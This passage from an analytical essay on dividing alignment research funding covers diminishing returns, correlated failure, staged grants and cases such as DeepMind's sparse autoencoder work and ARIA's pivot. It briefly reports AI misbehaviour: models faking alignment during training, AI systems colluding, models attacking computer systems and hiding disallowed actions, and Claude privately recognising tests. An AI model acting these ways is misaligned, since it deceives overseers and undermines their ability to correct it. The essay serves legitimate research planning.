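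The exact shares matter less than dividing the money at all. Splitting the $10 million into equal thirds also gains 16.2 units, and splitting it in proportion to the scores of 1, 2 and 3 gains 15.6. Equal shares do worse when the budget is small. With $2 million, they gain 4.8 units, about the same as giving everything to C, while the best division gains 5.4.

Dividing the money also protects against bad estimates. Suppose doubling C's spending would solve 1% of its problem instead of the estimated 5%. The division in the table would still gain 11.3 units, 86% of what a funder who knew the true figure could achieve, while giving everything to C would gain 2.1 units.

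All this depends on diminishing returns. If each dollar spent on C did as much good as the one before, the funder should give C the whole budget.

### When one success is enough

We have assumed so far that the gains from different agendas add up, so the expected total doesn't depend on whether the agendas tend to succeed and fail together. But some alignment agendas are alternative routes to the same result, and the world may need only one of them to work. A funder should then worry about correlated failure, in which several agendas fail together because they share an assumption.

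Suppose agendas D, E and F have 60%, 55% and 40% chances of success, and the funder can afford two of them. D and E both depend on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so their results have a correlation of 0.8. F doesn't depend on that assumption, and its result is independent of theirs. A funder who ranked the agendas by chance of success would pick D and E.

The chance that D and E both succeed is

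0.6 × 0.55 + 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.45) = 0.525.

E therefore succeeds without D only 2.5% of the time (55% minus 52.5%), so the chance that at least one of D and E works is 62.5%. F succeeds without D 16% of the time (40% of 40%), which raises the chance for D and F to 76%. F is the least likely of the three to succeed, but it adds far more to D than E does. If the funder later funds E as well, the chance rises only to 77.5%.

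The answer changes if both agendas must succeed. D and E both succeed 52.5% of the time, but D and F only 24%. A proof that a system stays within certain bounds is of little use unless somebody has stated the right bounds, so research on proofs and research on stating bounds are parts of one solution. Funders who diversify by spreading their money across such parts may end up with several incomplete solutions.

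The 0.8 is a guess, because nobody has a record of alignment agendas succeeding and failing from which to calculate a correlation. But the funder doesn't need an exact figure, since F is the better partner as long as the correlation between D and E is above about 0.25. Experts can also answer the easier question of whether E's chance of success would be above or below 40% if D turned out to have failed. If it would be below 40%, F is the better choice.

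Agendas that share no assumptions can still fail together if the problem is harder than expected. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone dividing a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. When one approach fails, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard, and a hard problem would make the other approaches less likely to work too. A calculation that treats F as fully independent of D is therefore probably too optimistic.

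### Seven techniques and what could defeat them

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find shared weaknesses in alignment. It starts from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

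Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating, following written principles
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher
- debate
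- iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own

They then went through seven conditions that might make a technique fail, and argued case by case about which techniques each condition could defeat.

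| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways, for example by behaving well only in situations like those in training | All except Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | All except representation engineering and amplification |
| Models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned | All except debate and Scientist AI |
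| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers won't accept the cost or lower performance that safety requires | Scientist AI, amplification |

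Two entries were too uncertain to call: whether debate would cost too much, and whether collusion could defeat Scientist AI.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. All three are the cheapest techniques to add to today's models, but a funder who supported only these would get little protection against any of the conditions that worry Dung and Mai most. Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, which together cover nearly every condition except dangerous generalization. Scientist AI and representation engineering are the only pair that share no definite weakness, though nobody knows how well they would work together.

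Dung and Mai argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. This is also the reason to prefer F to E. They think public funders are better placed than companies to pay for Scientist AI, because a company that accepted its costs could fall behind competitors.

Funders should use the table as a list of questions to ask. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than new experiments. They count any condition with a "non-negligible" chance of making a technique fail as a failure mode, so a 5% chance and a 95% chance count the same. Funders can't use the table to calculate a correlation like the 0.8 between D and E. The table also covers techniques rather than whole agendas, and leaves out evaluations and most work on formal guarantees. Some of the judgments are also unstable. Dung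 and Mai list amplification among the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but in their own discussion they describe four that apply to it, including deception and collusion.

Shared assumptions can also become less plausible while the grants that rely on them are still running. Five of the seven techniques depend on models not learning early in development to pretend to be aligned. Dung and Mai cite tentative empirical evidence from 2024 that sufficiently capable models may do this. If that evidence holds up, a funder's grants for human feedback and representation engineering would both become less valuable, even if the funder considered them separate bets.

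### Dividing researchers instead of dollars

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem since 1990, when Kitcher asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* how a community should divide its scientists among rival methods. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-ray photographs or by building toy models and guessing. They all agreed that X-rays were more likely to work, so they all used X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

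In Kitcher's simplest model, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If N scientists are available and the two methods never both succeed, the number who should use the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for toy models, and k is 0.1. The formula gives 13.5 chemists for X-rays. If 13 use X-rays and seven use toy models, the community has a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% if everyone uses X-rays. If there were seven chemists or fewer, all of them should use X-rays, just as A should get nothing from a budget under $4 million.

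Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that nothing could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks their work benefited science, even if du Toit was wrong to believe the theory on the evidence he had. A funder can likewise support an agenda that it expects to fail.

Kitcher also argued that ambition can produce a sensible division without a planner. If everyone who uses the winning method has an equal chance at a prize, some people will leave a crowded method for one with fewer rivals. This works well when adding workers quickly raises a method's chance of success and the methods are similarly promising. It works less well in the example above, where prize-seekers would settle at 18 on X-rays and two on toy models, for a 56% chance of success.

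Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that this custom divides researchers efficiently among research programmes when a second success adds little, because it draws more of them to promising programmes while still giving some a reason to try the others.

If Kitcher and Strevens are right about alignment, funders could back good researchers and let them choose their own agendas. But their models assume that scientists know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one harder than the other. When everyone could see everyone else's choice, most worked on the harder project, which was the best use of so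 many people. As each scientist saw fewer of the others' choices, a majority moved to the easier project, and eventually nobody worked on the harder one.

Later work gives more reasons for doubt. In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen modelled a trade-off between impact, speed and the chance of success, and found that scientists who maximize credit don't form particularly effective communities. Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that Strevens's argument works only if the first published result is usually true. He cites one project in which only about 39% of published psychology findings held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Since the priority rule gives people little credit for checking a result, an alignment funder may have to pay for that work directly.

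It is also unclear how much a community gains from mavericks, who deliberately avoid what others are doing. In a simulation in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), mavericks vastly outperformed scientists who followed others or worked alone. But *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found errors in the argument and concluded that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Diminishing returns and the risk of correlated failure are stronger reasons to fund several agendas than a general liking for mavericks.

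### Asking recommenders for curves

In most scoring methods, experts give each agenda a single number, which isn't enough to divide a budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks for something closer to the table of successive millions in its S-process, short for "simulation process".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that each recommender gives every application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. A recommender might think an organization's first $100,000 essential, the next $400,000 useful and anything beyond that a waste. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to defer to each. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money. Recommenders can adjust their curves after talking to one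 another, and Tallinn can change the final grants.

Because the S-process doesn't average recommenders' opinions, it can fund an agenda that only one of them favours. Suppose three recommenders have $1 million each. All three think a conventional agenda would produce 5 units of value per million. One thinks an unusual agenda would produce 9, and the other two think it would produce 1. The unusual agenda averages 3.7, so a funder who averaged the estimates would give all $3 million to the conventional one. If the recommenders each spend their own share, the unusual agenda gets $1 million. The fund says it designed the S-process to generally favour applications that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than those that every recommender is excited to fund.

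In the 2024 round, 12 recommenders worked in three tracks and recommended $19.01 million. In one extreme case, the AI Objectives Institute got $419,000 from the Fairness track and nothing from the other two. The fund also created an artificial recommender whose curves were the average of the other recommenders' curves. The institute got another $119,000 from this artificial recommender, which controlled only about 9% of the money in the round.

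This is the best existing way to turn scores into a budget, because recommenders report diminishing returns as part of their assessments. But an agenda's most enthusiastic recommender may be the one who overestimates it most, and Wang's test on rejected papers gave no reason to think that one keen reviewer is a good sign. The method also can't show that two applications are substitutes, because each has its own curve. A recommender may value both D and E highly, even though funding D removes most of the reason to fund E. Recommenders have to notice this and lower one of the curves themselves.

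### Dividing money between worldviews

Some disagreements are too deep to settle with a curve for each applicant. Open Philanthropy had this problem when choosing between causes such as global health, farm animal welfare and AI risk. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy's policy was to devote significant money to every worldview it found highly plausible.

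Karnofsky's main reasons for a funder to diversify were uncertainty and diminishing returns. He didn't think funders shared investors' need to avoid ruin, because doing no good isn't especially bad in the way bankruptcy is. He guessed that, in causes like AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If each gets an equal share of the money, together they achieve 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. If the best one gets everything, it achieves 10. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good only when the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

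People also bring different worldviews to alignment. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years will favour work on current models, while someone who expects it in thirty may favour theory. Karnofsky's argument from diminishing returns applies directly to dividing a budget among these worldviews, as does his point that a funder whose staff know several areas can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best.

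Another of his arguments applies less well to alignment research. He suggested that people with different values, if they didn't know who would end up rich, would agree that the rich should pay for some of everyone's priorities. That is a reason to be fair to people with different values, but alignment researchers mostly disagree about facts, such as when superintelligence will arrive. Fairness doesn't require a funder to support an agenda based on a mistaken forecast.

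Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the money into "buckets", one per worldview. The size of each would depend partly on how plausible the worldview was and how much was at stake if it was right. However, *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* argues that splitting money by cause first can hide the merits of individual projects, and that the split goes out of date as the best opportunities get funded. Fixed buckets can also bring back partition dependence, since the number of buckets affects how much each one gets. A funder who uses buckets should regularly compare the weakest grant in each with the best rejected proposal in the others, and move money when the gap is large.

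### Whose portfolio matters

Some funders should support only one agenda. In the example, a donor with $300,000 should give it all to C. Even with $1 million, the best division achieves only 3% more than giving everything to C, which probably wouldn't justify the time spent investigating B. Karnofsky likewise said that worldview diversification didn't make sense for someone giving $100,000 a year.

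The field as a whole needs to fund some work on each promising agenda, but individual funders don't need to support them all. A small donor who gives everything to C makes the field's funding more diverse, because most of the existing money goes to A. ARIA could reasonably begin with a single agenda for the same reason.

Specialization goes wrong when funders make the same choice without telling one another. Suppose two funders have $4 million each, and each gives $2 million to B and $2 million to C. That split would be best for either funder alone. Together they gain 13.3 units, about 5% less than they would from the best division of $8 million. If ten funders did this, they would gain 27.0 units instead of 36.6, because none of their $40 million would go to A. Funders could avoid much of this loss by sharing their plans before they commit, as Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation also suggests.

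A dominant funder has less room to specialize. Coefficient Giving provides more than half the AI safety money that Manifund expects in 2026, so its portfolio largely determines the field's, and no other funder could fully replace its funding if it dropped an agenda.

### When spreading money thinly wastes it

The strongest practical objection to dividing a budget is that some agendas achieve nothing below a certain level of spending. In the earlier case, C achieves nothing until its total spending reaches $4 million, and then gains 12 units. A and B still have logarithmic returns, and the funder has $6 million.

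| Division of $6m | A | B | C | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if C had logarithmic returns | $1.2m | $2.5m | $2.4m | 6.2 |
| C gets nothing | $2.9m | $3.1m | $0 | 9.1 |
| C gets enough to start | $0.7m | $2.3m | $3.0m | 17.4 |

The division that would be best under logarithmic returns is now the worst of the three, because C's $2.4 million buys nothing. The funder should either give C enough money to produce results or leave it out.

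Kitcher found the same thing when he assumed that each method needed a critical mass of workers, so that extra workers helped little at first, then a lot, then little again. The community should divide if it had enough scientists to develop both methods fully, and everybody should join the better method if there were only enough for one. In between, the best choice depended on how promising the two methods were and how many people they needed.

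Funders also need a minimum amount of staff time for each agenda. Karnofsky thought that having one full-time staff member on a cause, with informed feedback from one to three others, helped enormously, and that adding more people usually helped much less. A funder with two grantmakers can't follow ten agendas well, even if the estimated returns favor funding all ten.

Before dividing the money, the funder should ask each applicant how small a grant could be and still let the work succeed, and what that grant would pay for. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so the funder should check their answers against what similar teams have spent. For each agenda, it can then compare the best division of the budget that funds the agenda at that minimum with the best division that leaves it out. If the minimum is too large for one funder's budget, the funder can promise part of the money on condition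 that others supply the rest.

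## Paying in stages and stopping what fails

A funder can make a grant conditional on other funders joining in, and can also make later payments depend on what the research has shown so far. Funders who score agendas usually treat each one as a single purchase, which undervalues any agenda they could test cheaply and drop if the test went badly.

In economics, a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to continue, expand or stop a project after learning more. The term comes from finance, where an option is the right to buy or sell something at an agreed price.

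### A pilot that reverses a ranking

Suppose a funder has 10 units of money and must choose between two agendas that would each take all of it. Agenda X has a 20% chance of producing something worth 60 and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so its expected net value is 2. Agenda Y is certain to produce something worth 13, which nets 3, so a funder who ranks the two by expected net value picks Y.

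Now suppose the first 2 units spent on X can pay for a pilot, leaving 8 for the rest of the work. The pilot gives a promising result 80% of the time if X is going to succeed and 20% of the time if X is going to fail. There is therefore a 16% chance that the result is promising and X would succeed (0.2 × 0.8), and the same chance that the result is promising and X would fail (0.8 × 0.2).

| Pilot result | How often | X's chance of success afterwards | Net value of spending the other 8 | Decision |
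|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 32% | 50% | 0.5 × 60 − 8 = 22 | Continue |
| Disappointing | 68% | about 6% | 3.5 − 8 = −4.5 | Stop |

The funder always pays 2 for the pilot and gains 22 in 32% of cases, so X nets

0.32 × 22 − 2 = 5.04.

X now beats Y, although its payoff and chance of success are the same as before. The improvement of 3.04 is the money saved by stopping (0.68 × 8 = 5.44) minus the value of the successes the pilot misses (0.04 × 60 = 2.4). If the funder could also put the 8 saved into Y at the same rate of return, the plan would net about 6.7.

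The pilot helps because nobody knows whether X will work. An agenda certain to be worth 12 would also net 2, but testing it would be pointless. Two agendas with the same score can therefore deserve different treatment, and wide uncertainty around a score can be a reason to fund a small test.

In this example, a funder designing the pilot should worry more about missing a success than about false hope. Missing a success forgoes 52 (60 minus the remaining cost of 8), while false hope wastes only 8. Failures are four times as common as successes, but lowering the detection rate by ten percentage points still lowers the expected value by 1.04, compared with 0.64 for raising the false-hope rate by the same amount.

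### What delay costs

A pilot takes time, and alignment research may be worth less if it arrives late. Suppose the delay cuts X's payoff by 40%, from 60 to 36. A promising result is then worth 0.5 × 36 − 8 = 10, and the staged plan nets 0.32 × 10 − 2 = 1.2. The funder would do better to commit to X immediately.

If delay destroys a share d of the payoff, staged X nets

0.16 × 60 × (1 − d) − 0.32 × 8 − 2 = 5.04 − 9.6d.

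This falls to 2 when d is about 0.32, so staging X is worse than committing to it immediately once delay reduces the payoff by about a third. But the funder can also choose Y, which is better than staging X once the reduction is just over a fifth. Committing to X immediately is never the best choice while Y is available.

The funder causes some of this delay. If a team finishes its pilot in March and the next payment arrives in September, the team loses six months to paperwork. The funder can avoid most of that wait by setting aside the second payment at the start and promising a decision within a few weeks.

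### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, with the information than without it. If a funder would continue funding an agenda after either result of a pilot, the pilot's result has no value.

Suppose the funder could learn for certain, immediately and for free, whether X would succeed. It would fund X in the 20% of cases where X succeeds and gain 50, and fund Y in the rest and gain 3, for an average gain of 12.4. Without that information it would choose Y and gain 3, so no study of X can be worth more than the difference, 9.4.

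Health economists use this calculation to decide whether a clinical trial is worth running. In a 2020 report for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues described good practice. Analysts model the treatments' costs and benefits, vary the uncertain inputs, and work out how often the treatment that looks best would be the wrong choice and how much would be lost by choosing it. They first calculate the value of perfect information, then estimate what a trial of a particular size would reveal.

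Suppose there is a 30% chance that doctors are using the worse of two treatments, and that the harm to each patient would be equivalent to losing $1,000. Perfect information would be worth $300 per patient, or $15 million if 50,000 patients will need treatment over the next ten years. A $20 million trial couldn't be worthwhile, but a $5 million trial might be. If the trial took five years, though, half the patients would already have been treated, and the most it could be worth would fall to $7.5 million.

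An alignment funder lacks the health economists' known number of patients and accepted measure of benefit, but it can still ask which uncertain estimate would change its decision and look for an experiment that would inform that estimate. In the earlier example, Agenda C stayed first only if doubling its resources would solve at least 3.3% of its problem. A pilot that can't help distinguish 2% from 5% isn't much use for this decision, even if it produces a good paper.

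### Waiting, searching and working in parallel

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why it can be a mistake to make an irreversible investment as soon as its expected benefits exceed its cost. One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has an expected net value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of $773, because the firm avoids owning a factory when widgets are cheap.

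A firm can learn about widget prices by waiting, because they change whether or not it builds. Waiting usually reveals much less about an alignment agenda that nobody is working on. Dixit and Pindyck note that when a firm can find out how hard a project is only by starting it, the information it would gain is a reason to start, even if the project looks slightly unprofitable.

Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives a rule for the order in which to try things. He imagines a row of closed boxes, each with a cost c to open and an unknown prize v, where the searcher keeps only the best prize. Each box gets a reservation value z, which solves

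c = E[max(v − z, 0)].

Each box's z is the prize the searcher would already need to hold for opening that box to be only just worth the cost. The searcher should open boxes in order from highest z to lowest and stop once the best prize so far is higher than every remaining z.

For X, 10 = 0.2 × (60 − z), so z is 10. For Y, 10 = 13 − z, so z is 3. A funder who has 20 units to spend and needs only one success should therefore try X first, even without a pilot. If X works, the funder stops with a net gain of 50. If X fails, the funder tries Y and ends with a net loss of 7. The average gain is 4.4. Starting with Y gains only 3, because a funder who already has Y's 13 would gain too little from X to justify spending another 10.

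A ranking by expected value would have put the two agendas in the wrong order. But Weitzman's rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. If X fails because of an assumption it shares with other agendas, the funder should lower its estimates for those agendas before choosing the next one.

Trying one option at a time can also be too slow. Richard Nelson, who studied military research and development at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961) for developing several designs at once while the work was still cheap, then choosing among them once tests had shown which was best.

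Suppose the funder has 12 units and finds a second agenda identical to X. The two succeed or fail independently, and only one needs to work. Running both pilots at once costs 4 units and has a 54% chance of producing at least one promising result, for a net value of 7.8. Running the second pilot only if the first disappoints nets 8.5, because the funder often avoids paying for the second. But running both at once is better if waiting for the second pilot would reduce the payoff by more than about 10%.

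### How ARPA-E changes its projects

The best evidence on what happens when a public funder has these options comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. Public funders usually leave researchers mostly alone after making a grant, but ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project or change its budget and timeline. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study how staff used these powers.

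Staff frequently modified projects, most often by changing their timelines. They responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Comparing projects of similar final size matters because a smaller project would be expected to produce less anyway.

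Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduces risk across a portfolio and can make research funding more productive when the funder is willing to take large risks at the start. Their results are consistent with staff cutting the right projects, but also with cuts disrupting projects that would otherwise have done better, because nobody can see what a cut project would have produced. Short-term outputs are also a poor measure of research whose main benefits may take a decade to appear.

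ARPA-E's design makes it easier to stop projects than it is at most funders. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its founding law gives programme directors both the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Directors serve renewable three-year terms, so a project may well outlast the person who championed it. They also needn't strictly follow reviewers' scores when recommending projects for funding, so they can choose one that looks risky, knowing it can be stopped later.

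The National Academies committee had data from only the agency's first six years and warned that this was too short a period for the firm conclusions policy makers might want. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on young technologies with most of their improvement still ahead. Several alignment agendas are at that stage, but their progress is harder to measure than that of an energy project, which can usually use volts or dollars per kilowatt-hour.

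Strict stopping can also discourage the kind of research a funder most wants, because a researcher who expects a harsh review in six months will choose something likely to work by then. The economist Gustavo Manso, whose work the committee cites, argues that short-term rewards and strict termination work well for improving known methods, but that exploring new ones requires tolerance for failure and a long time horizon.

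### Why open-ended research is hard to stop

*What Is Not a Real Option* (Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, 2004) makes the strongest objection to treating research as an option. Unlike a financial option, a research project has no expiry date or market price by which its owner can tell that it is worthless. The team can try another method if the first fails, or look for a new use if the intended one disappears. Since nobody can prove that the next attempt won't work, funders who have the right to stop rarely do.

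If the funder in the example never stopped, staged X would net 2, the same as committing immediately, or less if the pilot caused any delay. Each time the funder ignores a disappointing result, it loses about 4.5 on average. Without delay, staged X beats Y only if the funder carries out at least a third of its planned stops.

The usual advice is for funders to set milestones and stopping rules before the work begins, when nobody is attached to it yet. Each rule should name a result, a date and a method of comparison, and funding should end unless someone makes a new case for continuing. It also helps if the person who decides whether to continue isn't the one who chose the project.

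This reply works, but Adner and Levinthal recognised that a team forced to stop when its original plan fails will sometimes have to abandon a better idea it found along the way. One compromise is to let researchers propose the new idea as a new project, which must compete with everything else the funder could support. The funder can then still support the better idea without letting the team change the old project's goal each time it misses one.

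Little is known about how well researchers judge when to give up. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino point out in *Learning When to Quit* that studies of innovation usually start with patents or published papers, which leaves out abandoned ideas. They studied proposals for internet standards because those records include the abandoned ones. Alignment funders could help by recording which grants they end and checking a few years later whether somebody else made the idea work.

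### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Alignment has had at least three prominent changes of course since the start of 2025, and the reasons for them were quite different.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, networks used to break a model's activity down into recognisable features. The method was hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something.

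The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. It trained the detectors on 4,046 examples. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from different sources, including tricks for getting past a model's safety training that were absent from the training data. The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

Linear probes did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

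Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but said it wasn't enough on its own to change direction, because it wasn't clear which tasks suited sparse autoencoders best. But other projects had also reported negative results on different tasks, and convincing successes were rare, so the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and kept the method as a tool.

This is a sensible way to treat weak tests. If agenda X began with a 20% chance of success, one disappointing pilot would lower that to about 6%, and a second, independent one to about 1.5%. But negative results from different papers may not be fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was one of the projects that influenced the DeepMind team, and two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on that team.

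*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results from that project kept misleading the researchers at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they had worked hard to find a strong rival method. A funder who had asked only whether sparse autoencoders did something interesting would have seen a promising pilot and paid for the next stage. A milestone should therefore name the best cheap alternative that the new method has to beat.

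The case also supports Adner and Levinthal. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and someone can always propose another variant. They named conditions for returning to the method, such as significant progress on its core problems. So far, later evidence has mostly supported their decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

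But an agenda can still be worth funding after one of its methods fails. Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that these concepts have to be untangled. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief came from misreading early evidence. In preliminary checks of a modern language model, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used different methods, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

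Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, sparse autoencoders were designed to solve a problem that networks mostly don't have, and the outlook for interpretability is better than the field thought. In that case, a funder who abandoned all interpretability research in 2025 because of the autoencoder results would have drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Stopping rules should state whether they apply to a method, a team or the whole agenda.

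### Changes that no experiment triggered

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had gone further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving safety problems directly, with regular experiments to measure progress. Other people's success also contributed to this change. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on whether Claude could tell it was being tested as one influence.

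Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. For years it had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Part of the reason was that a model's mechanisms are hard to explain completely, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern what safety work now needs. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide disallowed actions, and researchers needed to find out why. Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they wrote was no longer a reliable way to detect problems.

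The team also had something better to move to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool did better than rival methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. A result like this is a reason to expand an agenda, and funders who write rules only for stopping work will be slow to act on it.

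ARIA had planned to award an £18 million machine-learning grant in a second phase, after a preliminary one, but cancelled it even though no result had failed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, says each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the grant was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway.

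Dalrymple had told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants for the second phase. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Until then, Dalrymple hadn't realised he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards, and ARIA moved the money to the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA later said it had also changed direction because timely international agreement on the safety checks it had hoped to promote had become less likely.

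Staging worked well here because ARIA learned something important before it made the big grant, and stopping cost far less than closing a new organisation would have. Applicants who had spent weeks on proposals lost out, though. The option to stop was also nearly useless because the person in charge hadn't noticed it, which is a good reason to put it in the plan.

A milestone tied only to the machine-learning work wouldn't have revealed ARIA's reason for stopping, or most of Anthropic's reasons for changing priorities. Reviewers of an alignment grant should therefore ask both whether the research has achieved what the team hoped and whether it is still needed. ARIA now lists some questions of the second kind for its programme, which is due to end in late 2027. One is whether today's alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes much more capable.

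### Short timelines and automated research

The loss from delay depends on when the research has to be ready. Suppose X is valuable only if finished before superintelligence arrives, and the chance of arrival is the same each year. If a funder thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within three years, the chance in any one year is about 21%. A pilot that delays X by a year then reduces the expected payoff by 21%, and staged X nets 3.06, almost the same as Y. A six-month pilot reduces it by 11%, and staged X nets 4.0. Funders with short timelines should therefore try shortening their pilots before abandoning them.

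In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how fast funders should spend on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%. In most cases, the best spending schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

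The comparison with actual spending is out of date because AI safety giving has grown so fast since then, but the argument for spending quickly still holds. Money left unspent when superintelligence arrives may come too late to help, so a funder who expects it soon has less reason to save. Another model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also supports faster spending when timelines are short. But in that model, donors can change their spending only once a decade, which is too coarse for planning a pilot.

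These models are about how much to spend each year, and they don't compare agendas. A funder can spend quickly and still work in stages by running many pilots at once, as Nelson recommended. The Cook and Corlouer model allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, after which the funder wants to spend everything it has left. Early pilots give the funder agendas to spend that money on. The money would buy very little if no agenda had got past the pilot stage and there were no trained people to hire.

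AI-automated research makes some pilots much quicker and cheaper. On the research problems in *TasteVal*, an AI run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's. If AI agents could do X's pilot for 0.5 instead of 2, and the rest still cost 8, X would net 6.54, ignoring delay. A faster pilot could matter more than a cheaper one. Reducing the delay loss from 40% to 10% raises the value of staged X from 1.2 to 4.08, enough to beat Y.

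Staged funding will mostly benefit agendas whose results are easy to score, so a funder who pays only for quick pilots will drift towards the practical work that experts already favour in surveys. For theory, a milestone might be a precise problem statement that outside researchers find useful, or a proof of a simplified case. These are weaker tests, so a single disappointing result should count for less.

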